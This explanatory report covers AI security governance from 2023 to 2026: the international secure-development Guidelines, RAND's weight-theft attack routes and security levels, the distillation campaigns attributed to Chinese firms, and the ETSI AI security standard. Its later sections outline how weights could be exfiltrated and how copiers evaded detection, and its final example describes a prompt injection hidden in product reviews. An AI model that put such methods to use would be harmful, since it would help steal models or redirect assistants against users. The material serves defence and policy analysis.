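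Twenty-three bodies from 18 countries put their seals on the document. A seal means that an agency endorses the advice, but it does not bind the agency's government. The US bodies were CISA, the NSA and the FBI. Every Five Eyes and G7 country took part, along with Chile, Czechia, Estonia, Israel, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore and South Korea. Most of the bodies were national cybersecurity agencies, but South Korea's was its National Intelligence Service, and Japan also included a secretariat for science policy.

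Only 13 of the 28 countries at Bletchley were among the 18. The other 15 included China, India, Brazil, Ukraine, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. The European Union had signed at Bletchley but did not endorse the Guidelines, although agencies from six of its member states did. Paul Brucciani of the security company WithSecure called the EU "a notable absentee" in Computer Weekly's *NCSC publishes landmark guidelines on AI cyber security*. At the time, the EU was negotiating its AI Act, which would turn some of the same advice into law.

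The agencies also thanked 17 outside contributors. The companies among them were Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Imbue, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI. The others were universities and research institutes such as RAND and the Alan Turing Institute. Meta had joined the July promises but is not on the list. Computer Weekly and AppleInsider's *New multi-national AI security guidelines are toothless and weak* both named Amazon too, but it does not appear in the official PDF's acknowledgements. Computer Weekly also overstated the companies' role by saying they had endorsed and co-sealed the text. They contributed to the drafting but did not promise to follow the guidelines.

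### Why the provider has to act

The agencies assign most of the work to the provider, which they define as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. They reason that users usually cannot see enough of a system, or do not know enough about it, to judge its risks.

A bank that offers its customers an assistant built on a rented model is both the developer's user and its customers' provider. The developer should therefore protect the bank, and the bank should protect its customers. The bank could hardly tell, for example, whether someone had poisoned the model's training data, while the developer at least has records it can check. Where a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell those further down the chain what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely. If a compromise could cause serious damage,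 such as a leak of confidential data, the provider should treat the risk as critical.

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, criticised software makers for selling products full of flaws and expecting customers to patch them. "We can't live in that world with AI," she told Ljunggren (2023), in *AI threat demands new approach to security designs*. However, the Guidelines cannot change who is legally responsible. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in *NCSC publishes guidelines on secure AI system development* that a business using an AI system may have duties under British and EU data protection law. If the assistant leaks customers' records, the bank cannot answer the regulator by blaming the developer.

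### From design to operation

The measures cover four stages of a system's life. At the design stage, the bank should first check that the task needs AI. It then works out how someone might attack the assistant and what a successful attack would do to its customers (threat modelling). Whether to train a model, adapt an existing one or rent one through an API is partly a security decision. So is the choice of model, since a simpler one may be easier to understand when something goes wrong. If the assistant can change files or send data to other systems, the bank should limit those actions, if necessary with a safeguard outside the model. Secure settings should be the default, and users should have to opt in to riskier functions. Answers should leave out details that mainly help an attacker. For example, withholding the probabilities behind a decision slows down extraction.

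Much of the advice on development concerns components that come from elsewhere. The provider should have a replacement ready for essential functions in case a supplier of models, data or software does not meet the provider's security standards. It should know where its models, datasets, prompts and logs are, and be able to restore a clean version after an attack. It should also document where the training data came from, what the model is for and how it may fail. The agencies suggest recording this in a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. They also warn about technical debt, the shortcuts engineers take to finish sooner and have to fix later. They expect a lot of it in AI because developers work fast and have few established methods.

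For deployment, the agencies recommend protecting the weights from direct theft with ordinary cybersecurity, such as access controls and separate environments for sensitive code and data. To counter extraction, for which they cite the paper by Tramèr and colleagues, they recommend controls on the query interface that detect and stop suspicious use. They mention differential privacy for very sensitive data but warn that strong guarantees can be difficult or expensive. The agencies advise providers to release a system only after testing its security, including by red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Providers are also advised to prepare for incidents, keep offline backups of critical data and give customers good audit logs at no extra charge, so that customers can investigate an attack themselves.

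Once the system is running, the provider should watch for sudden and gradual changes in its behaviour. A gradual change can be a sign of tampering, or it may mean only that customers have begun to ask different questions. The provider should log inputs as far as privacy law allows and look for ones designed to deceive the model. Updates should install automatically. Because a new prompt or dataset can change what a model does, the agencies advise treating major changes as new versions and letting customers try them first. The provider should also let outside researchers look for weaknesses and report them, and should share what it learns.

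These recommendations are sensible, but they contain almost nothing measurable. The agencies wrote them as descriptions of an organisation that already follows them ("You know where your assets reside"). They give no figure for how many queries should raise an alarm or how many staff may access the weights, and they are not ranked by importance. Prompt injection appears only in the introduction, as an example of an attack. The document's most useful defence against it is the advice to restrict what an AI system can do, which limits the damage even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

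### Why governments treated model security as a shared concern

In public, officials mostly cited the speed of AI development. Cameron said in NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* that governments and industry had to act together to keep up with it. But speed is a better reason to hurry than to cooperate, since one government can usually write advice faster than eighteen. The case for acting jointly depends on how AI systems are built and on who bears the losses when one fails.

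Companies in many countries use the same few models and software libraries. If an attacker plants a backdoor in a popular model, a bank in Chile and a hospital in Norway may both install it. The British paper for Bletchley compared this risk to the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, an American software firm. Attackers tampered with its product, and customers around the world installed malicious code with a routine update. Such a weakness is best repaired where the component is made, but this only partly explains why 18 countries acted together. All seven companies that made the July promises were American, so the United States could have dealt with most of the leading models alone. Other governments had more to contribute on open-source components and on the many firms in their own countries that build products on someone else's model.

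Attackers also work across borders, and a country that protects its own developers may only send them elsewhere. Suppose, as an illustration, that five developers in different countries have models of similar value, and that each faces a 5% chance of theft in a given year. If the thefts are independent and k of the developers cut their chance to 1%, the chance that at least one model is stolen is

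1 − 0.95^(5−k) · 0.99^k.

The chance that a thief steals at least one model is 22.6% if none of the five developers improves its security. It falls to 19.4% if one does, 16% if two do and 4.9% if all five do. A thief who needs only one good model still has a fair chance if some developers remain careless.

The calculation overstates the benefit of partial efforts because it assumes that attackers do not change their targets. If attackers who give up on the two protected developers turn to the other three and raise the chance of theft from each from 5% to 8%, the chance of at least one theft is 23.7%, slightly higher than before anyone improved. The calculation also assumes that thefts are independent, which is doubtful. If all five developers use the same faulty library, one attack may succeed against all of them, so the chance of at least one theft is lower than the formula gives but the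 damage is greater. Both corrections strengthen the case for common protection. The weak point of common protection is membership, because a developer in a country outside the agreement counts as much in the formula as one inside it.

A developer cannot switch off a stolen copy of its model's weights on someone else's computer the way a bank can cancel a stolen card. The British paper also warned that thieves may be able to remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, say, malware. Prevention therefore matters more than it does for many other thefts, and governments have reason to care about developers abroad because their own citizens may be harmed. The harm shrinks with time, because a model that leads the field today may be ordinary in two years. The argument hardly applies to open-weight models, whose makers have already given the weights away, though a tampered copy is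 still a danger.

The BBC's *AI must have better security, says top cyber official* reported a worry that competing companies would rush products to market without thinking about misuse. A company can also neglect security without being careless, because it counts only its own losses. In a second illustration, again with invented figures, a security control costs 10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. A theft would cost the firm 100 million and everyone else 1 billion.

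| | Loss if the model is stolen | Yearly value of cutting the chance by 4 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | 100 million | 4 million |
| Everyone else | 1 billion | 40 million |
| Total | 1.1 billion | 44 million |

The firm declines the control because it would pay 10 million to save 4 million, although the control is worth 44 million to everyone combined. A national government can make the same mistake. If only a tenth of the outside loss falls in the firm's own country, the control is worth 8 million to that country, which is less than it costs, so a government that considers only its own residents would not require it. This is the strongest economic reason for countries to act together, since each gains from precautions that others have little reason to require.

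The result depends on the size of the loss to others, and nobody in 2023 had good estimates of what a stolen model would cost the public. If that loss were below 150 million, the control would cost more than it saved, even counting the benefit to the public. The example also supports stronger action than the agencies took. With advice alone, the firm would still have to spend 10 million to save 4 million. To change its decision, a government would have to require the control, subsidise it or make the firm liable for at least 150 million of other people's losses. Voluntary guidance can help a firm that would benefit from better security but does not know how to achieve it, but it gives a firm little reason to adopt a control that the firm has calculated will cost it more than it saves.

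Companies like joint texts because separate national rules are a burden on suppliers. A developer that sells in 18 countries would prefer to document its training data once, and the tenth action of the G7 code encourages common technical standards. In 2023 companies could mostly only hope for this saving, because a voluntary text replaces no national law and, with the EU outside the agreement, suppliers could expect at least one large market to set its own requirements. But the Guidelines gave later rule-makers a common list of measures to start from.

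### Rivalry, spying and general wording

States also compete over AI, even when they cooperate on its security. In her speech calling for secure development, Cameron warned that China would use leadership in AI to secure "a dominant role in global affairs". A government that sees its country's best models as a strategic advantage will want to protect them, but has less reason to help a rival protect its own. Rivalry therefore favours agreements among allies, and most of the 18 countries were allies or close partners of the United States. Their ties made agreement easier, but the group did not include some of the states whose hackers most worried the agencies.

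Several of the agencies that put their seals on the 2023 Guidelines, or their parent organisations, also hack other people's systems, and a flaw in a widely used AI library could be useful to them. An agency that finds one must choose whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for its own operations. Governments openly defend some hacking. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States*, a later agreement on the trade in commercial hacking tools, accepts that many such tools have legitimate uses. The 2023 Guidelines ask companies to share what they learn about weaknesses but put no matching duty on the agencies. The agencies still have reason to give good advice, since their own governments use AI and would suffer from weak systems, but companies cannot assume the agencies have told them everything they know.

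The Guidelines are general, and a third objection is that a text which 23 bodies must accept will contain only what none of them opposes. But the number of signatories is not the whole reason. The paper that the British government published on its own before Bletchley was just as general, and several passages in the Guidelines closely match it, including the list of assets to protect and the advice on preparing for incidents. The Guidelines were probably also general because researchers had no dependable defence against several of the attacks and the agencies were writing for every kind of machine learning at once. More specific work had begun on the narrower problem of protecting model weights. RAND published an interim report on it in 2023, according to Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who wrote the final version.

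### Critics and the agencies' answer

Reporters noticed at once that the guidelines had no binding force. In *US, Britain, other countries ink agreement to make AI 'secure by design'*, Satter and Bartz described the recommendations as mostly general and the document as one of a series of government initiatives, "few of which carry teeth". Malcolm Owen of AppleInsider was harsher, calling the text a wish list that companies could ignore without penalty. He added that developers who already understood security would learn little from it.

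Owen was right about penalties. The complaint that developers already knew all this is weaker, because the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that build systems on models hosted by others or reached through an API. OpenAI may not need a reminder to protect its weights, but a bank installing its first assistant may well not know that a downloaded model can carry malicious code.

Others objected to the scope. Satter and Bartz noted that the Guidelines cover neither the proper uses of AI nor how developers gather their data. Norm Eisen of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Common Dreams (2023), welcomed the agreement as a step forward for security but said AI could do harm elsewhere, such as through disinformation in elections. A document from cybersecurity agencies could hardly have settled such questions. A fairer criticism would have been that governments had no plan to follow the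 advice with law. Forrester's *This Week In AI, UK Edition* observed that the British government had left AI regulation out of its legislative programme that month.

Easterly defended the agreement in interviews, telling Satter and Bartz that countries had for the first time affirmed that security mattered more at the design stage than attractive features, low prices or speed to market. She told Ljunggren that the agencies had done as much as they could "at this point in time". The NCSC and CISA also promised to review the text regularly and asked for feedback on how organisations had used it. This answers the criticism that the guidelines were vague better than the criticism that they were weak, because the agencies could make the advice more precise but had no power to make it compulsory. Brucciani saw an advantage in voluntary guidelines, which are quick to produce because they need no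 legislation. He compared AI to molten glass, which people can shape only until it cools.

American lawyers expected the Guidelines to gain some legal force, even though they set no penalties of their own. Many state and federal laws already require companies to take "reasonable" or "appropriate" security measures, and in 2023 it was unclear what those words meant for an AI system. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* advised developers to compare their practices with the Guidelines, because regulators might use them as the baseline. A company that had ignored the Guidelines could then be penalised under an existing law.

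## 2024 to 2026: theft and copying of frontier models

The 2023 Guidelines told developers to protect model weights with ordinary cybersecurity, but did not specify how strong the protection had to be. The strength needed depends on who is trying to steal the weights. A criminal who makes no progress in a few weeks will probably look for an easier target, but an intelligence service can spend years on a single company. From 2024, researchers worked out in detail what it would take to stop an intelligence service. Developers also had to deal with rivals who copied a model's abilities without breaking in.

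### Why model weights became a national security question

Running a stolen model costs far less than training a new one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. As well as the weights, a thief would need the architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

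The theft of a model affects more than its developer when the model has abilities the developer wants to keep from the public. According to *After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino, Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had hacking abilities it judged too dangerous for public release. The model was the first to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's 2026 testimony to a committee of the US Congress. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model so that they could repair their software first, a plan that works only while nobody else has the weights.

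Few losses of frontier models are known. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared them with researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Both leaks came from people who already had the files. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Those secrets concerned Google's computing infrastructure, not model weights.

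No foreign state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights so far. Rosen and Covino argue for protection against states but cite no such case. Fear of such theft has some basis, because states have stolen comparable secrets. RAND cites Operation Aurora, a campaign that took trade secrets from Google and other leading US companies. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that no theft has happened, but it also means nobody can say how likely one is.

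### Routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal or copy a model, grouped into nine categories. The first four categories also apply to ordinary office networks. Attackers exploit a software flaw to run their own code, steal an employee's login, break the system that checks logins, or bypass it, for example by finding a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. The fifth category is specific to AI and includes tampering with machine-learning software, writing prompts that make a system execute code, and copying a model from its answers.

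The other categories involve more than direct hacking. Attackers can reach data indirectly, for instance by measuring the signals a computer gives off while it runs. They can enter the building, where a $180 USB cable is enough to take full control of a device. They can also compromise a supplier, bribe or threaten people, or have an agent apply for a job. Strong defences in one category don't make up for weak ones in another, because a thief needs only one complete path to the files.

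The experts rated how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker against an average technology company. They mostly agreed about what amateurs and criminals could do but differed widely about states. The ratings are therefore informed opinion, and they are least reliable for the attackers who matter most to governments. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a company that prepares for criminals may never have considered them.

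### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

Each security level (SL) describes a system that can probably stop one class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, reprint the definitions of the classes:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time for one operation | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
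| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years | Up to $1 billion |

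Insiders are in the same class as crime syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a syndicate, but already works inside the organization.

At SL1, a company uses a reputable cloud provider, encrypts the weights, requires two-factor authentication and records who opens the files. At SL2, it keeps the weights on servers rather than laptops and hires outsiders to test its defences. SL2 amounts to following good industry practice without gaps, but RAND warns that it does not protect against insiders.

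At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and even authorised staff cannot read the files directly. They submit tasks through a restricted program and receive only the results. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and that two people should approve every change to sensitive code. Staff with access go through extensive screening every six months. The company also needs two independent layers of defence, each able to hold if the other fails completely.

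At SL4, the weights are kept on physically separate machines, and hardware limits how much data can leave. The company also uses confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted except inside a sealed area that runs only approved code. An intruder who controls the rest of the machine still can't read the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips and did not yet resist physical attacks. SL4 also requires a security team of about 100 people, four independent layers of defence and checks on investors who might put pressure on the company.

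SL5 isolates the weights from outside networks, except for copies that serve users from inside tamper-proof devices, which would answer queries but have no way to output the weights. Nobody had built such a device for large models, and RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND also defined SL5 cautiously, as a system that one could "plausibly" claim would stop most top-priority state operations.

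The experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are most useful for finding gaps, and a missing SL2 measure is a clear weakness. But even a company with every SL4 measure can't conclude that it is safe from spies.

### How long a model takes to leave

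Model weights have one advantage over most secrets, which is their size. A spy can photograph a document or memorise a password, but a frontier model fills terabytes. If a model has P weights of b bits each, and a link carries r bits per second, copying takes

t = P · b / r seconds.

A model with one trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. A thief can first round each weight to 4 bits, which according to RAND still gives decent performance. This reduces the file to 500 gigabytes and the transfer time to 67 minutes.

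One of RAND's examples for SL3 is a server that accepts any code from a researcher but returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. Extracting the compressed copy would then take 143 years. RAND also suggests a more generous limit of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with no more than about 50 accounts having such a quota. An attacker who controlled all 50 could extract the compressed copy in ten months. RAND adds that a quarter of some models might already provide dangerous abilities, and extracting a quarter would take about ten weeks. The limit therefore has to cover everyone's combined output as well as each person's, as in RAND's other suggestion of less than 1% of the model's size per year. For this model that is 20 gigabytes, and even the compressed copy would take 25 years to extract.

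RAND's example for SL4 is a limit of 5% a year, enforced by hardware such as a cable that cannot carry more. That is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3,200 bytes a second, which is roughly 800 tokens of text. This might be enough for one server, but a data centre that answers millions of customers would need far more. The operator could give each server its own limit, but an attacker who controlled 100 servers could then take a different part of the model from each. This explains why RAND's experts argued heatedly about the measure. It suits research and storage, where little data has to leave, much better than a popular public service.

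### Where developers stand

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including firms from Europe, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised, among other things, to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders to protect proprietary and unreleased weights. This went further than the White House promises of July 2023, which had left out existing models. The companies also agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. They did not agree on a security level, and each company again decided how much investment was enough.

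The frameworks that followed differ a good deal. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, compared two of them as they stood in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI named no concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo concluded that leading companies did not plan to secure their systems robustly. Competition discourages them from doing so, because a company that invests heavily in security on its own may fall behind.

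Anthropic published more detail when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said it had introduced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and an initial limit on outgoing traffic. It designed the controls mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim they would stop sophisticated insiders or determined states. This protection falls short of a full SL3 on RAND's scale.

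Outsiders can't check such statements against RAND's levels, which RAND offered as a guide rather than a standard for certification. Some US states have since passed laws requiring large developers to publish their security practices. Rosen and Covino wrote in 2026 that most frontier companies remained vulnerable to highly capable state and criminal attackers. If they are right, the industry as a whole had not reached SL3 two years after RAND described it.

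Nevo proposed reaching SL5 through a two-to-three-year programme led by the White House. It would start with pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. Full-scale data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would test their security every quarter by attacking them. Nevo wanted this option ready so that the country could quickly protect a model that turned out to be strategically important. In 2026, Rosen and Covino were still recommending a small pilot.

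### Research insights are harder to contain

A thief could also take unpublished techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give the thief one model that works immediately, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. The thief can only use the technique, however, with enough chips, data and engineers.

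The limit on outgoing data does not protect important ideas, because an idea may fit into a few sentences. It may also appear in code and on a slide, and be known to everyone who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 routes of attack, including former employees, glances at a screen and skilful questions at a party. The experts worried most about people. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of staff discussions about the company's technology, but did not reach the systems on which it builds its models.

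The study sets out five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) against the same classes of attacker. These levels add to the measures for weights, and a company can choose a different level for each, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people know all of it. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At ISL3, the company labels documents by sensitivity, keeps formal lists of who may see each project and monitors staff for unusual behaviour.

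At ISL4, employees must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and take holidays, during which irregularities may come to light. The company may plant false information in documents to trace a leak. At ISL5, nobody may work on more than one of the most sensitive projects, and some staff might live on site.

Such rules can slow down the research they protect, since AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several projects. Experts from intelligence agencies mostly considered measures such as soundproof rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation decide which insights to protect this way, and point out that publishing some of them would benefit science. ISL3 seems a sensible aim for most unpublished work at a leading company,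 because it covers insiders without requiring military-style security in the office.

### Distillation as copying without a break-in

A competitor can also learn from a model through the front door. In distillation, the developer of a weaker model (the student) writes a large number of prompts, such as programming tasks, sends them to a stronger one (the teacher) and collects its answers. It discards the bad ones and trains the student on the rest. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

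L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.3 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds only 0.1. The student thus becomes more and more likely to write what the teacher would have written. Its weights remain its own, which distinguishes distillation from the exact extraction of a small model described earlier.

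The teacher's answers are most useful when they include its chain of thought, the working it writes out before its conclusion, because the student can then learn the method as well as the result. Meserole warned that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards. The copier chooses which answers to collect, and a million programming answers would contain few examples of the teacher refusing a dangerous request.

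Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use. Google reported one campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of a much larger effort, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. A limit on queries per account would hardly have slowed the campaign, because the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy honest customer could easily reach.

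The White House took up the accusation in an April memo. On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, warned in a joint advisory about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (NSA, 2026). The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Z.AI had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, but those commitments concerned protecting its own weights.

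According to the agencies, the companies bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The agencies advise US developers to compare suspicious activity across companies, since each may see only a small part of a campaign. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. That could spoil the copied data, but honest customers suspected by mistake would unknowingly get worse answers too.

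Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day as groundless and without legal basis. The ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some US companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary. Its comparison is weaker, because the Chinese models it refers to were released openly, whereas the American companies sell access on terms that forbid such copying. But calling this copying "theft" blurs the difference between breaking a supplier's terms and breaking into its servers.

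### How much distillation explains

The US agencies say the scale and sophistication of these companies' distillation show that it is the core of their development strategy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as one of several new techniques that helped DeepSeek compete with American models using less computing power.

The known quantities fit the second view better. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that, so distillation can't have replaced the first and most expensive stage of training. It could still have mattered a lot in the later stage, where a model learns particular skills from far fewer examples. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own R1 model, to teach smaller models to reason. Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax,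 about 16 times that number, and 150,000 to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of it.

Some details of the advisory are also questionable. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train V3 and R1. Both came out months after the first versions of V3 and R1, so they could have contributed only to later updates. Moonshot's supposed sources include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download. The agencies have better support for calling DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the figure covered only the final training run, and that analysts put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

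The scale of the copying shows how much effort went into it, but not how much it improved the models. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which outsiders cannot do for these companies' models. Companies that rely on distillation must also keep finding ways to access newer models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last once American companies get better at detecting the copying, Axios reports.

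### Whether open-weight models make protection pointless

The best open-weight models come from China, and Rosen and Covino estimate that Chinese AI is seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If so, anyone who waits long enough can download a model comparable to today's secret ones. Spending billions to guard weights that will soon have little value would then seem wasteful. RAND accepts part of this reasoning and leaves openly released models out of its study.

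But the months in between can matter. Suppose a new model finds serious flaws in common software, and defenders with early access need four months to repair them. If attackers have to wait seven and a half months for an open-weight equivalent, the defenders finish in time. If thieves take the weights after one month, attackers can use the model for three months before the repairs are complete. Delaying attackers helps less where organisations are slow to install updates. RAND mentions criminals who used flaws identified between 2010 and 2012 to attack computers from 2015 to 2018, and no realistic head start would have protected those victims.

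The gap also depends partly on security, because if distillation and stolen insights help other developers catch up, better protection slows them down. Meserole worried that a company might distil a model and release the copy openly, giving all kinds of criminals its abilities without its safeguards. In that case, a failure of protection would have helped create the open-weight model that seems to make protection pointless. How far this is true depends on how much distillation helps developers catch up, which is unsettled.

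The objection does show that protection is worth most for models clearly ahead of anything available for download and for the techniques behind the next ones. SL3 is probably worth its cost for any such model, because it also stops criminals and disloyal staff. SL5 is harder to justify on present evidence. It would cost tens of billions of dollars to preserve a lead of several months with each new model, and makes sense only if those months could decide something as serious as a war or a large-scale attack.

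## 2024 to 2026: how a British code became a European standard

Most organisations that use AI need guidance on ordinary security precautions, rather than on protecting model weights that an intelligence service would spend years trying to steal. The 2023 Guidelines described these precautions only in general terms. The UK government set out to turn that advice into a list of requirements that a company could claim to meet. It planned to publish a voluntary code first, then develop a standard from it at ETSI. The process took 19 months from the first consultation to the published standard.

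### The consultation and its critics

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a draft code with 12 principles and asked for views between 15 May and 9 August 2024. According to the *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), DSIT received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations, many of which were trade associations speaking for their members. Among the individuals, 44% were security or IT professionals and 20% were academics. Of the 72 respondents who said where their organisation had its headquarters, 54% named the UK, 26% named North America and only 7%, or about five, named another European country.

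Of the 116 respondents who answered the question about the two-step plan, 80% were in favour and 11% against. Some of the 13 or so opponents saw no need for a new standard, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately. Between 83% and 90% of those who answered supported each of the 12 principles.

Respondents were less satisfied with the detail. Only 45% thought the draft told organisations enough to improve their security, and 32% thought it did not. The UK government called the 45% a majority, and did not add more detailed requirements because it did not want the code to be prescriptive. It commissioned a separate implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost, 62% expected financial or other effects, but very few gave figures. The government gave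 no figure either when it replied that a successful attack would cost more than good security.

Some objections changed the text. "Data controller" already has a meaning in data protection law, so DSIT replaced it with "data custodian". It cut back the detailed requirements on testing, partly because no international framework for red teaming existed, and added a thirteenth principle on disposing of data and models. The government wrote in its response that it had strengthened the provision on continuous monitoring of infrastructure from "should" to "shall", but the code it published on the same day, 31 January 2025, has "should", as does the European Standard.

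### What the standard requires

ETSI published the requirements as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and as a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December. The requirements hardly changed, and the standard's definition of end-users still refers to expectations in "the voluntary Code".

The 13 principles contain 72 numbered provisions, which follow an AI system from design to disposal. A company that claims to meet the standard has to satisfy every "shall" that applies to it. A count of the provisions in ETSI's text gives this distribution:

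| Phase | Subjects of the principles | Provisions with a "shall" | Recommendations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Training, secure design, threats and risks, human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Development | Assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | Information and help for users | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | Updates, monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

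Maintenance has the weakest requirements. Operators have to log what the system and its users do, but ETSI only recommends analysing the logs for signs of an attack. It also recommends, but does not require, using independent security testers.

For nearly every principle, ETSI names the roles with the most responsibility. For example, the Developer is mainly responsible for documenting data, models and prompts, but shares responsibility for the asset inventory with the System Operator and the Data Custodian. ETSI also added a link to EU law that the British code lacked. Under the EU AI Act, a Developer can be a "provider", and a System Operator can be a "deployer", or a provider if it changes the system.

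### Three provisions in a small shop

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives the example of a small retailer whose chatbot recommends products and tracks orders. If the shop rents the language model from a large AI company through an API, the AI company is a Developer. The shop is a System Operator because it runs the chatbot, and also a Developer because it built the chatbot around the model.

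The shop has to limit the chatbot's permissions on other systems to those it needs, and assess the risk of each. To track an order, the chatbot needs to read a delivery status, but not to change addresses, issue refunds or search the customer database. The shop can write a small program that looks up one order at a time and takes the customer's identity from the login, never from the model's output. If hidden text in a product review causes the model to request a stranger's order, the program does not return it. To check this, an employee can log in as one customer, try to get the chatbot to reveal another customer's order, and record the result.

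A second provision requires the shop to re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use. It might write 50 attacks, such as product reviews with hidden instructions, and try them before launch. Even if all 50 fail, the model may not be safe. If each attack has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all 50 fail is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This is 5% when p is 5.8%, so the shop can be reasonably confident only that fewer than about 6% of similar attacks would work. With 1,000 failed attacks, the limit drops to 0.3%. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack the shop did not think of.

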